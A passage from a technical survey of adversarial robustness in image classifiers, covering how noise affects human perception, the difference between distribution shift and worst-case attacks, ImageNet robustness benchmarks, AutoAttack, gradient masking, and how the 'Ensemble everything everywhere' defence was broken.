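In a separate count, Bartoldson and colleagues treated an image as valid if at least two of the four judges labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this fairly generous rule, 727 images, or 7.3% of the test set, were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people made the same wrong choice, which suggests that the noise had made the image look like a recognisable object of another class, while the remaining invalid images showed nothing clear.

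Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%, and the estimate for people from 90.5% to 96.5%. People could still read 1,902 of the 2,629 images that the network got wrong, so most of its errors are real. But if a benchmark keeps the original label for the other 727, a network's answer will be counted as wrong even when it matches what everyone sees in the picture. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this invariance problem on MNIST, and these results show that it also occurs at a perturbation budget most researchers had considered safe.

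### Noise that misleads people

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether noise designed to fool a network can also fool a person, using 38 people and ten ordinary ImageNet networks. They designed noise that fooled all ten networks at once, because such noise is more likely to work on a system the attacker cannot inspect. They also gave each network an extra first layer that imitates how the eye blurs the edges of a scene. The noise budget was 32/255, which is large enough to notice.

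Each image appeared for about 63 milliseconds, then flashing patterns cut short further processing. The person then chose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog". As a control, the researchers turned the same noise upside down before adding it, which keeps the amount of noise the same but removes almost all of its effect on networks. Of the 35 people who sorted cats from dogs, 29 were less accurate with the adversarial noise than with no noise, and 22 were less accurate than with the upside-down noise.

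In another condition, both available answers were wrong. For example, someone might see an aeroplane with noise designed to suggest a dog and have to answer "cat" or "dog". People chose the class the noise suggested more often than chance, so the noise did more than make the picture harder to see.

People with unlimited time generally still gave the original label, so Elsayed and colleagues could say that their changes had fooled people who saw the images only briefly but had not changed the true class. The images therefore remain valid tests of a classifier.

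Much fainter noise has a measurable effect even without a time limit. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), nearly 400 people in each of three experiments saw two nearly identical versions of a photograph and were asked, for example, which was more like a cat. With budgets from 2/255 to 16/255, people chose the version that the networks favoured roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. This slight preference could appear without anyone changing how they would label the photograph.

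Results depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) found that people could often anticipate the label a machine would give to an adversarial image. People can guess that label without seeing the labelled object themselves. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) that the agreement was weak and partly reflected educated guesses from cues such as colour. Agreement fell almost to chance when they controlled the choice of images and the available answers.

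Noise designed on robust networks has a far stronger effect on what people see. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023), in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, compared noise designed on an ordinary ResNet-50 with noise designed on adversarially trained versions, and asked people to sort the altered images into nine animal categories. Noise from the ordinary network hardly changed people's answers. When the noise came from a network trained at an L2 budget of 3 and the attack budget was 30, about 90% of answers no longer matched the original category. When the attack aimed for a particular animal, people named that animal 60% of the time, compared with 11% expected from guessing. Blending in a photograph of the target animal, within the same budget, had no such effect.

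Training a network against noise makes the noise that still fools it more meaningful to people. A robust network has learned to ignore much of the fine detail that an ordinary attack exploits, so the attacker has to alter something the network still relies on. These results suggest that people often rely on it too, although it typically took about twice as much noise to change people's answers as often as a robust network's.

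An L2 budget of 30 is small compared with the typical distance of 130 between two ImageNet photographs, but large compared with the standard ImageNet test. That test limits the change to each value in an image to 4/255. A 224 by 224 colour image has 150,528 values, so changing each by the full amount gives an L2 distance of √150,528 × 4/255, or about 6.1. In Gaziv and colleagues' experiment, the chance of people naming the intended animal first passed 10% above that, at a distance of 9. The result is therefore a reason for caution about large budgets, but it does not show that the standard test contains many invalid images.

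"Misled" is also probably the wrong word here. The participants saw each image for only 200 milliseconds, but follow-up tests with exposures of 100 to 800 milliseconds gave much the same result. If people still do not give the original answer after a longer look, it makes more sense to say that the picture now shows a different animal. In that case, a classifier that changes its answer along with them has made no mistake. Elsayed and colleagues acknowledge that claiming that people with unlimited time are wrong about a picture requires better evidence of the truth than human labels.

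### Where robust classifiers and people disagree

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tests whether robust networks categorize the world much as people do, as experiments with these networks might suggest. It looks for images on which two robust ImageNet classifiers strongly disagree. If one classifier categorizes as people do, people should agree with it.

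They used BigGAN, a network that generates pictures from a list of random numbers and a class label. For two classifiers with probabilities P₁ and P₂, and two different classes A and B, they searched for the picture x that maximises

log P₁(A | x) + log P₂(B | x)

The sum is high only if the first classifier is confident of A and the second is confident of B. The search gave BigGAN a mixture of the two classes. In each of up to 500 rounds, it tried 22 candidate pictures and moved towards the better ones. The search needed no gradients, so a defence that hides gradients would not have stopped it.

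The researchers used four adversarially trained classifiers, which form six pairs, and eight classes such as "lion" and "race car", which form 56 ordered pairs. For each classifier pair and each class pair, they kept the three most divisive pictures, or 6 × 56 × 3 = 1,008 in all. Sixty people then chose between the two classes, with ten people judging each picture.

On pictures designed to target it, each classifier matched people's answers 48.6% to 51.3% of the time, no better than a coin toss. By comparison, the majority answer of nine people who saw a picture matched the tenth person's answer 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. The classifiers did no better on pictures that all ten people agreed on, so human uncertainty does not explain the result.

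The design forced the average over the four classifiers to be 50%, because a person who agrees with one classifier of a pair disagrees with the other. It did not force each classifier's score to be near 50%. In a simulation in which people's preferences followed one of the classifiers, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%. With real participants, none of the four stood out in this way, although their robust accuracy ranged from 42% to 62%.

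Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust models that had not been used to make the pictures, because an attack aimed at one classifier exploits that classifier's own peculiarities. These models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time on average, and the best of them 73.2% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The models agreed with each other no more often than they agreed with people.

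These percentages are weak evidence of how the models behave on average, because the researchers selected the pictures for disagreement. On ordinary photographs of lions and race cars, the models and the people would presumably almost always agree. People also had to pick one of two classes, even when a picture looked like neither. Every model in the study was robust, so we can't use the results to judge whether adversarial training helps. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte had found in 2020 that it does on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where people tended to agree with the robust model when it and an ordinary model disagreed.

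The results are also compatible with the models' robust accuracy. Adversarial training constrains a classifier's answers only within a small distance of natural photographs, and the generated pictures could fall outside that range. Among the 17 models, those with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more reliably, though a sample this small could easily miss a moderate relationship.

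## How does an attack differ from an ordinary shift in the data?

Classifiers also fail when nobody is attacking them. Fog, a cheap camera or an unfamiliar drawing style can make test images differ from the training images, a difference researchers call distribution shift. These changes don't depend on which classifier is being tested, whereas an attacker chooses changes that make a particular classifier err.

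### Average error and worst-case error

To measure robustness to a shift, researchers draw changes from a fixed distribution Q and average the errors:

average error = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ E₍c∼Q₎ [ 1{f(c(x)) ≠ y} ]

Here c is a change such as adding fog, f(c(x)) is the classifier's label for the changed image, and 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false. If an attacker may use any change in a set S, the error becomes

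worst-case error = E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over c ∈ S of 1{f(c(x)) ≠ y} ]

For an attack, a maximum over possible changes replaces the inner average, so a single change that causes a misclassification is enough to count the image as an error, however rarely that change would occur by chance.

Suppose there are 1,000 allowed fog patterns, all equally likely, and exactly one of them fools the classifier on any given image. A tester who adds one random pattern to each of 10,000 images will see about 10 errors and report 99.9% accuracy. The worst-case accuracy is zero, because an attacker can always choose the pattern that fools the classifier on each image. Testing more images with random patterns makes the 99.9% estimate more precise but doesn't move it toward zero.

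Trying several patterns on each image helps if the tester counts an image as correct only when the classifier gets it right with every pattern. With k random patterns per image, the expected accuracy is 0.999^k, which is 99.0% for 10 patterns, 90.5% for 100 and 36.8% for 1,000. If only one pattern in a billion were bad, random search would almost never find it, but an attacker with access to the classifier's gradients still might.

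Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, drew the same distinction with a slightly different formula. They defined adversarial robustness as the lowest accuracy that any single small change causes across the whole dataset. Taken literally, this requires the attacker to use the same change on every image, as with a patch designed for all scenes. If each image in the fog example had one bad pattern, and these were spread evenly over the 1,000 patterns, the most damaging single pattern would fool the classifier on only 0.1% of images. Most robustness tests let the attacker choose a new change for each image, so the formula should take the maximum error for each image and then average over images.

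Worst-case error matters most when an attacker chooses how to change the image. Nobody can arrange the fog in front of a car, so average error better predicts how often fog will cause mistakes. But rare errors are still a problem at scale. A system that is 99.9% accurate on foggy pictures would make about 1,000 mistakes a day if it processed a million of them daily.

### Random and optimised weather

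In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) compared random fog and snow with versions designed to fool a classifier. Their fog comes from the diamond-square algorithm, which fills in a grid from coarse to fine. It sets each new point to the average of its neighbours plus a random amount. The fog attack uses gradients to optimise the algorithm's parameters, so the result still looks like fog. The snow attack places flakes at random and optimises their intensity and direction.

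In the example pictures, random fog and snow barely affected the classifier, while the optimised versions made it give the attacker's chosen label with high confidence, even though the optimised snowflakes were fainter than the random ones. These examples illustrate the difference but do not measure how often random or optimised weather causes errors. The fog and snow attacks became part of ImageNet-UA, a benchmark that tests defences against attacks they were not trained on.

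In *Investigating the Corruption Robustness of Image Classifiers with Random p-norm Corruptions*, Siedel, Shao and colleagues (2023) added six kinds of nearly invisible random noise to CIFAR-100 images, including one with an L2 limit of 0.5, which is also a standard limit for attacks. The average error of an ordinary network rose from 23.2% to about 26.1%, whereas attacks at the usual limits can reduce the accuracy of ordinary networks to almost zero. Training on mild random L2 noise removed the increase but raised the error on clean images by 1.6 percentage points.

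### The ImageNet test sets

Researchers have built several alternative test sets for ImageNet classifiers:

| Test set | What differs from ImageNet | Selected against a classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | 15 corruptions, each at five strengths | No |
| Stylized-ImageNet | A program repaints the photographs in artistic styles | No |
| ImageNet-R | 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions | No |
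| ImageNetV2 | New photographs, collected in the same way as the old ones | No |
| ImageNet-A | 7,500 unaltered but difficult photographs | Yes, against ResNet-50 |

ImageNet-C, by Hendrycks and Dietterich, covers noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as JPEG compression. Some corruptions are harder than others, so they divide a classifier's errors on each corruption, added up over the five strengths, by those of AlexNet:

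CE_c = Σₛ E(f, c, s) / Σₛ E(AlexNet, c, s)

E is the error rate and s is the strength. The average over all 15 corruptions is the mean corruption error. For ResNet-50 it is 77%, although on clean images ResNet-50 makes only 55% as many errors as AlexNet. Much of its improvement over AlexNet on clean images therefore did not extend to corrupted ones. RobustBench also has a leaderboard for corruptions, on which Croce and colleagues simply average accuracy over corruption types and strengths.

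*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R. ImageNet's creators had told annotators to collect photographs, not paintings or drawings, so renditions were largely new to classifiers trained on it. An ordinary ResNet-50 misclassified 7.9% of photographs from 200 classes and 63.9% of renditions of the same classes.

ImageNetV2 was meant to have no shift from the original test set, yet accuracy on it was 11 to 14 percentage points lower. Hendrycks and colleagues report that a later analysis found biases in how its makers had selected the photographs, and estimated that correcting for them would reduce the drop to 3.6 points.

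### Between a shift and an attack

ImageNet-A lies between the two kinds of test. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) downloaded photographs and ran ten crops of each through two versions of ResNet-50. They discarded a photograph if either network recognised any crop, or gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often the same confusion could appear and picked clear photographs by hand. For dragonflies, 8,925 of 81,413 downloads remained after the first filter, 1,452 after the second and 80 after the selection by hand.

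The researchers chose these unaltered photographs because a particular classifier got them wrong. The errors carried over to other models, as they can with adversarial examples. DenseNet-121, which they had not used to select the photographs, scored about 2%, while ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on standard photographs from the same classes. The researchers estimated human accuracy at about 90%.

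A fixed test set stays the same as classifiers improve, whereas an attacker can adapt to them. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above that level, each extra percentage point of accuracy on ImageNet came with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Repeating the selection against a newer model would produce a different and probably harder set of photographs.

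Taori and colleagues also used video tests that come closer to an attack. Each test takes a video frame and up to 20 neighbouring frames that people see as almost identical, then scores the classifier on the frame it handles worst. The frames are natural, but the worst one is chosen separately for each classifier.

### Does robustness to one predict robustness to the other?

Comparing accuracy on shifted images can be misleading, because a better classifier tends to do better on everything. Taori and colleagues give the example of one model that scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on shifted images, and another that scores 90% and 76%. The second has the higher accuracy on shifted images but loses far more to the shift. They therefore defined effective robustness as

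ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

where acc₁ is accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted test, and β is the shifted accuracy that one would expect from an ordinary model with the same standard accuracy. They estimated β by fitting a curve to 78 ordinary models.

Across 204 models, robustness to artificial changes was a poor predictor of robustness to natural ones. Effective robustness on ImageNetV2 had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to PGD attacks. A strong relationship would be hard to detect on ImageNetV2, since almost all the models had an effective robustness within about two points of zero, but Taori and colleagues reached similar conclusions with the other natural shifts. Only training on larger and more varied data improved robustness to several of these shifts, and the gains were small.

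Adversarial training helped in the video tests, as one might expect, since the training and the tests both involve the worst of many small changes. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points on one test and 4.9 on the other. On the worst frames, they were still an average of 8.5 and 0.7 points less accurate than comparable models without adversarial training, because they started from a lower accuracy.

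The same problem appears in the ImageNet-R results that Hendrycks and colleagues reported for ResNet-50:

| Training | Error on photographs | Error on renditions | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 63.9% | 56.0 |
| Adversarial, L∞ budget 4/255 | 25.1% | 68.6% | 43.5 |
| With style-transferred images | 8.9% | 58.5% | 49.6 |
| With two other kinds of distorted images | 8.0% | 53.2% | 45.2 |

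The adversarially trained network has the smallest gap but makes the most errors on both kinds of picture. But Taori and colleagues tested another adversarially trained model, with a modified design, that beat its ordinary counterpart on ImageNet-R by 5.7 points.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* uses the last two rows to argue that training on artificial changes can help with natural shifts. The benefit depends on the shift, however. Style-transferred images discourage a network from relying on texture, but they don't show it what shops look like in another country. A network trained on photographs of North American shop fronts had an error rate of 27.2% there and 56.7% in France. Adding style-transferred images to its training raised the error in France to 59.3%.

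Adversarial training can also help with corruptions. Feuer, Joshi and Hegde (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of Distributionally Robust Models*, found that an adversarially trained ResNet-50 kept 65% of its ImageNet accuracy on corrupted and stylised images, while an ordinary ResNet-34 kept 47%. But the adversarially trained network started at 44% accuracy and the ordinary one at 73%, so the ordinary network still classified more of the altered images correctly, about 35% against 29%. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that a defence that attackers had already defeated still made a classifier's answers more stable under small everyday changes.

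Training for corruptions gives almost no protection against attacks. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *OODRobustBench*, tested CARD-Deck, then the top method on RobustBench's corruption leaderboard. It scored 96.5% on clean CIFAR-10 images and 83.5% on shifted ones, but 1.0% under attack at a budget of 8/255. A small network trained against PGD attacks scored 83.4% on clean images, 64.6% on shifted ones and 49.4% under attack.

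### Attacks on shifted images

Real attackers may have to work with foggy or blurred pictures, whereas the usual test attacks clean ones. OODRobustBench combines the two by first applying a shift c and then letting the attacker add a perturbation δ:

error = E₍c∼Q₎ E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over δ ∈ S of 1{f(c(x) + δ) ≠ y} ]

Li and colleagues ran this test on 706 models with 23 shifts, including the 15 corruptions from ImageNet-C. They used a faster attack than AutoAttack because each model needed 80 evaluations. For models trained against L∞ noise, robust accuracy fell by an average of 18 points on CIFAR-10 and 27 on ImageNet. Fog alone lowered it by 30 points on CIFAR-10.

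Robustness on ordinary images predicted robustness on shifted ones. For most shifts, a straight line explained over 90% of the variation between models. RobustBench had found such a trend earlier, but Li and colleagues point out that its tests covered only three shifts and 39 models. Only part of each gain on ordinary images carries over to shifted ones. On ordinary images, the best CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 70.7% and a much weaker model had 43.3%, a gap of 27 points. On shifted images, they had 44.4% and 25.3%, a gap of 19 points.

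Li and colleagues extended the lines to predict that a model with perfect robust accuracy on ordinary images would reach only 66% on shifted CIFAR-10 images and 43% on shifted ImageNet images. For ImageNet, a ten-point gain in robust accuracy on ordinary images would add only about one point on foggy images. These predictions go well beyond the range of any existing model and assume that methods do not change. Some of the shortfall may be unavoidable, since noise of 8/255 sometimes hides the object from people even in unshifted CIFAR-10 images, and fog could make this more common.

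Some models fall far below the line. One with a robust accuracy of 60.9% on ordinary images lost 46 points when the researchers added random Gaussian noise before the attack, compared with an average loss of 9 points. A model that scores well on attacked images may therefore still lose much of its accuracy when a camera adds random noise to them.

### When a stronger shift reverses the ranking

Even for a single type of shift, the best model can depend on its strength. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, added ten levels of random noise to MNIST digits. They trained small networks on clean digits and the mildest noise, using ordinary training and more than 20 methods meant to improve robustness to shifts. Two of these methods, CAD and Mixup, changed places as the noise increased:

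| Standard deviation of the noise | CAD | Mixup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 94.1% | 93.2% |
| 0.40 | 78.7% | 84.1% |
| 0.48 | 58.6% | 69.2% |

Each figure is the average for the three networks that did best at the first level. CAD's lead at that level is within the variation between networks, but Mixup's lead of more than ten points at the third level is much larger. The networks that did best at one level were often significantly worse than others under stronger noise. Using larger networks reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

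The researchers suggest that some networks rely on small local details, which work well until the noise is strong enough to destroy them. Averaging accuracy over several noise strengths can hide the resulting collapse. If one model scores 90%, 85%, 80%, 40% and 5% at five strengths, and another scores 70%, 65%, 60%, 55% and 50%, both average 60%.

### Image-text models

CLIP and other image-text models changed the results on natural shifts. In their 2022 comparison, Feuer and colleagues found that a large CLIP model kept 94% of its ImageNet accuracy on natural shifts such as sketches and unusual photographs. It kept only 68% on corrupted and stylised images, little more than the adversarially trained ResNet-50 did.

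One likely reason is that pictures unusual in ImageNet are common on the web, where CLIP's training data came from. Hendrycks and colleagues made this point about models trained on Instagram photographs, which include the kinds of renditions ImageNet leaves out. A drawing of a lighthouse is a shift for a model trained only on photographs, but perhaps not for CLIP. Similarly, *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think* reports that even a mild shift can hurt CLIP more than a model trained from scratch if CLIP rarely saw that kind of shift in its original training.

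In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested whether adversarial training helps image-text models handle changes other than pixel noise. Their 22 models included ordinary CLIP, six versions of CLIP that other researchers had adversarially trained, and SigLIP2, a newer model. The adversarially trained versions had an accuracy of 34.2% on ImageNet-A and 31.6% on photographs of objects with misleading words attached, both lower than ordinary CLIP.

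The ImageNet-A result may exaggerate the harm from adversarial training. Jia and colleagues describe the models' accuracy on ordinary ImageNet as comparable, but if the steep relationship Taori and colleagues found also holds for CLIP, a loss of two points there could mean a loss of 16 or more on ImageNet-A. The audit also did not include pixel attacks, so it cannot show how much protection the adversarial training gave in return.

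Ordinary CLIP did worst on generated pictures of ten kinds of animal, with an accuracy of about 38%. Jia and colleagues made them by searching for text prompts that led an image generator to produce pictures a target classifier got wrong. One prompt described green dogs in clothes stretching on a foggy day. The search started with 20 prompts per animal and mixed and altered them over eight generations. It also favoured pictures that CLIP rated as similar to a plain description of the animal. That rating is a weak substitute for asking people, so some of the pictures may not show the animal clearly.

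SigLIP2 did best in almost every test. It differs from CLIP in both its training data and its loss, so the comparison can't show which of these helped. Nobody had selected or optimised the test images against SigLIP2 itself.

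## How is a robustness claim tested, and how do tests go wrong?

A failed attack doesn't prove that a classifier is robust, because the attack may have missed a perturbation that causes an error. Measured robust accuracy can therefore only stay the same or fall as testers try more attacks on the same images.

Robust accuracy under several attacks depends on which images each attack breaks. If three attacks each succeed on 30 of 100 images, robust accuracy is at most 70% when they all break the same 30, and at most 10% when no two break the same image. A tester should therefore count an image as broken when any attack succeeds on it. Averaging accuracy over the attacks overstates robustness. A defence that keeps 80%, 60% and 20% accuracy against three attacks averages 53%, but an attacker would use the third. Croce and colleagues list this kind of averaging among the faults of DEEPSEC, an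 earlier benchmark of defences.

### AutoAttack

PGD needs a step size, a number of steps and a loss, and a poor choice of any of them can make a defence look strong. AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, leaves the tester nothing to tune. It runs four attacks in order, each one only on the images that survived the previous attacks:

1. A version of PGD that sets its own step size. It starts with large steps, halves them when progress stalls and carries on from the best image so far. Its loss is cross-entropy.
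2. The same attack with another loss, the difference of logits ratio.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, instead of the highest loss within the budget.
4. Square Attack, a black-box method that uses no gradients. It alters random square blocks of the image and keeps the changes that help.

The second loss matters because cross-entropy can fail when a network's scores are very large. Take an image with a score of 5 for the correct class, 3 for the runner-up and 1 for a third class. If a defence multiplies every score by 20, the answer stays the same, but the correct class now leads by 40. Its probability differs from 1 by only about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸, which a computer working in standard 32-bit precision rounds away. All the slopes then come out as zero and the attack can't move. The difference of logits ratio avoids this by dividing one gap between scores by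 another:

loss = −(z_y − z_r) / (z₁ − z₃)

Here z_y is the score of the correct class, z_r is the highest score of any wrong class, and z₁ and z₃ are the highest and third-highest scores overall. In the example, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5 before the multiplication and −(100 − 60)/(100 − 20) = −0.5 after it.

For almost all the models that Croce and colleagues collected, robust accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than in the original papers. One CIFAR-10 network had a reported robust accuracy of 58%, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 53.4%.

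### Gradient masking

Three of the four attacks follow gradients, so a defence can defeat all three by making its gradients useless. This is called gradient masking. The gradient stops pointing towards adversarial examples, although they still exist nearby.

In the simplest case, a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest of 16 levels, which are 17/255 apart, before classifying the image. A tiny change to a value almost never alters the rounded result, so the slope is zero and PGD stays where it started. But the classifier is still vulnerable, because an attacker with a budget of 8/255 can push nearly half of the values (8 in every 17) over a rounding threshold in any chosen direction, and each of those then changes by a full 17/255.

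The remedy is to round as usual when computing the network's answer, but to leave the rounding out when computing the slopes. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner introduced this trick, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018). They also gave several warning signs of gradient masking:

- A one-step attack does more damage than an attack with many steps.
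- A black-box attack does more damage than a white-box one, although the white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where a gradient attack finds none.
- Accuracy stays above zero however large the budget. With a budget of 128/255, an attacker could turn every image into the same plain grey, so a classifier that still beats guessing has survived only because the attack is failing.

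Attacks with more steps did more damage to the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, and examples made on a copy did less damage than examples made on the network itself, as expected when gradients are not masked. But a defence can mask its gradients without showing any of the warning signs. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a finding by Li and colleagues that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training that splits the loss into clean and adversarial parts, masks gradients under some training settings.

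Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used such methods to break recently published defences. Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry did the same in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). In *AutoAdvExBench* (2025), Carlini, Rando and colleagues count eight broken defences in the first paper and thirteen in the second.

The second result was in some ways more discouraging, because by 2020 researchers knew about gradient masking. The inventors of several of the defences had already tested them with adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for that particular defence, but had not made those attacks strong enough. Tramèr and his co-authors concluded that thoroughly applying known ideas was now enough to break a defence.

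### RobustBench and the current scores

RobustBench tries to avoid these problems by excluding the kinds of defence on which standard attacks are unreliable. A classifier on the leaderboard must satisfy three rules:

- Its gradients are generally not zero, which excludes the rounding defence.
- It gives the same answer every time it sees the same image. Randomness makes the gradients noisy, and it also makes it unclear what counts as a correct answer.
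- It does not solve an optimisation problem each time it classifies an image, because computing gradients through such a loop is difficult or extremely expensive.

These rules could exclude a good defence. Croce and colleagues accept this because they know of no standard test that works well on these kinds of defence, and they would rather have reliable scores than a complete list. They run AutoAttack on each model themselves and invite others to submit stronger attacks. The leaderboard lists the lowest accuracy anyone has found for each model.

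These are the best scores in the tables that Croce and colleagues publish:

| Dataset | Budget | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | L∞, 8/255 | 75.2% | 42.7% |
| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 78.6% | 59.7% |

The first row is the network by Bartoldson and colleagues. The CIFAR-10 tables contain no entries newer than 2024. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports a higher ImageNet figure than the one given here, 71.0% under AutoAttack, for much larger models trained on far more data.

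Adversarial training has held up well against stronger attacks. Mądry and colleagues measured 45.8% accuracy under attack for their network in 2017, and RobustBench now lists it at 44.0%. But four other defences from 2019 and 2020 score between 0% and 1.4%, close to the 0% of an ordinary network.

AutoAttack can miss many adversarial examples, even on models that the leaderboard accepts. Some entries add a new component to a network that others had already adversarially trained, so the leaderboard shows the addition's effect. MeanSparse, for example, suppresses small variations in a network's internal values. The CIFAR-100 row comes from RobustBench's separate leaderboard for that dataset.

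| Addition | Without it | With it, under AutoAttack | With it, under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, on the top CIFAR-10 network | 73.7% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| MeanSparse, on another CIFAR-10 network | 71.1% | 72.1% | 68.9% |
| MeanSparse, on the top CIFAR-100 network | 42.7% | 44.8% | 42.3% |
| Neural ODE block, on a CIFAR-10 network | 66.6% | 71.3% | 64.2% |

All four additions seemed to raise robust accuracy by 1 to 5 percentage points, but all four gains disappeared once testers adapted the attack. BPDA was enough to remove MeanSparse's gain. For the neural ODE block, which replaces part of the network with a differential equation, the testers added adversarial examples made on the original network.

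### Robustness across budgets

A leaderboard score measures robustness at one perturbation budget, and a classifier that leads at 8/255 may trail at 4/255 or 12/255. *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) measures the whole range of budgets at once with minimum-norm attacks. These attacks look for the smallest change that makes the classifier err, as do FAB and the original search by Szegedy and colleagues.

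If the smallest successful change that the attack finds for image x has size d(x), the robust accuracy at any budget ε is the share of images with d(x) > ε, so one run gives the robust accuracy at every budget. Suppose the sizes for five images are 0, 2/255, 5/255, 9/255 and 12/255, where 0 means that the classifier misclassified the unchanged image. Robust accuracy is then 60% at a budget of 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 10/255.

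No single attack finds the smallest change on every image, so Scionis and colleagues combine several and keep the smallest change found for each image. They measure computation in queries, meaning forward or backward passes through the network. They build the combination greedily, at each step giving more queries to the attack that brings the largest improvement per query. They chose the combinations using 17 models and tested them on 13 others, with 1,000 images per model.

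At the standard budgets, the largest combination, with 12,000 queries per image, did at least as well as AutoAttack on all 13 test models under L2 and lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.5 points more. One ImageNet model's robust accuracy fell from 20.3% to 15.5%. Under L∞, the norm that most defences train against, AutoAttack was still stronger by an average of 0.2 points.

Under L2, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking as the perturbation budget varied. Some of these moves may mean little, because several models were within a point or two of one another. The choice of norm matters more. The model that ranked first under L∞ kept 66.7% accuracy at an L∞ budget of 8/255 but only 7.8% at an L1 budget of 12, which is enough to turn four pixels from black to white.

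Extra queries can only lower a curve, so Scionis and colleagues suggest testing a new defence with few queries first. They reject it if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below the full curve of an established defence. This saves time, but the established defence's curve is also only an upper estimate that a better attack could lower. Scionis and colleagues also warn that their method can't fairly test a defence that masks gradients, because every attack in the pool uses them.

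### The "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence

In 2024, Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that seemed to offer high robustness without adversarial training. They named it "Ensemble everything everywhere". It classifies an image in three stages:

1. It makes several copies of the image at different resolutions, adds random noise to each and feeds them all to the network together.
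2. It takes a set of class scores from several layers of the network, instead of only from the last one.
3. It combines these scores with a rule called CrossMax. The rule subtracts each layer's highest score from all the scores of that layer, then subtracts from each class the highest remaining score that any layer gives it. The final score for a class is its third-highest value across the layers, so one or two badly fooled layers cannot decide the answer.

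The defence did well against AutoAttack. Its gradients also seemed to be informative, because optimising a blank picture without limit towards "cat" produced cat-like features, as it does with adversarially trained networks.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its inventors' code and attacked it at a budget of 8/255:

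| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy without CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same, averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further tuning | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Plain PGD beat AutoAttack, probably because 500 steps gave the random errors in the gradients time to cancel out.

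The attack improved most when Zhang and colleagues replaced CrossMax with a simple average of the layers' scores, which made the network much easier to attack. To find out whether CrossMax had provided real robustness or hidden the gradients, they made adversarial examples on the simplified network and tested them on the full defence. Most of the examples worked there too, so CrossMax had mainly been hiding the gradients. This is probably because each final score depends on just one layer's value, and a slight change to the image can switch which layer that is.

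The next attack averaged over the defence's random noise using expectation over transformation, the method behind the 3D-printed turtle. For the last row, Zhang and colleagues used more steps, with up to 100 random draws in each, and a loss based on the gap between scores instead of on probabilities.

They also tried the self-adjusting PGD from AutoAttack with one more technique, which was to start with three times the permitted budget and shrink the perturbation in stages until it fit. Starting with a larger budget makes it easier to find a promising direction early on. This attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 13.8%, and taking the better of the two attacks for each image lowered it to 10.9%.

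Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported somewhat higher robustness for larger versions, some of them adversarially trained. They had not released those models, so Zhang and colleagues could not test them.

### Two checks that would have caught it

Zhang and colleagues argue that two existing checks would have exposed the problem. One is to plot the loss around an image along two perpendicular directions, one of which leads to an adversarial example. For the full defence, the plotted surface was covered in spikes, where gradient steps quickly get stuck. When they held the random noise constant, the surface became much smoother.

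The other is a unit test by Zimmermann and colleagues, which checks whether an attack can find adversarial examples that are known to exist. The tester replaces the network's last layer with one trained so that every test image is guaranteed to have an adversarial example within the budget. An attack that can't find these examples is too weak to support any claim about the original network. The attack from the original evaluation found them only 60% of the time.

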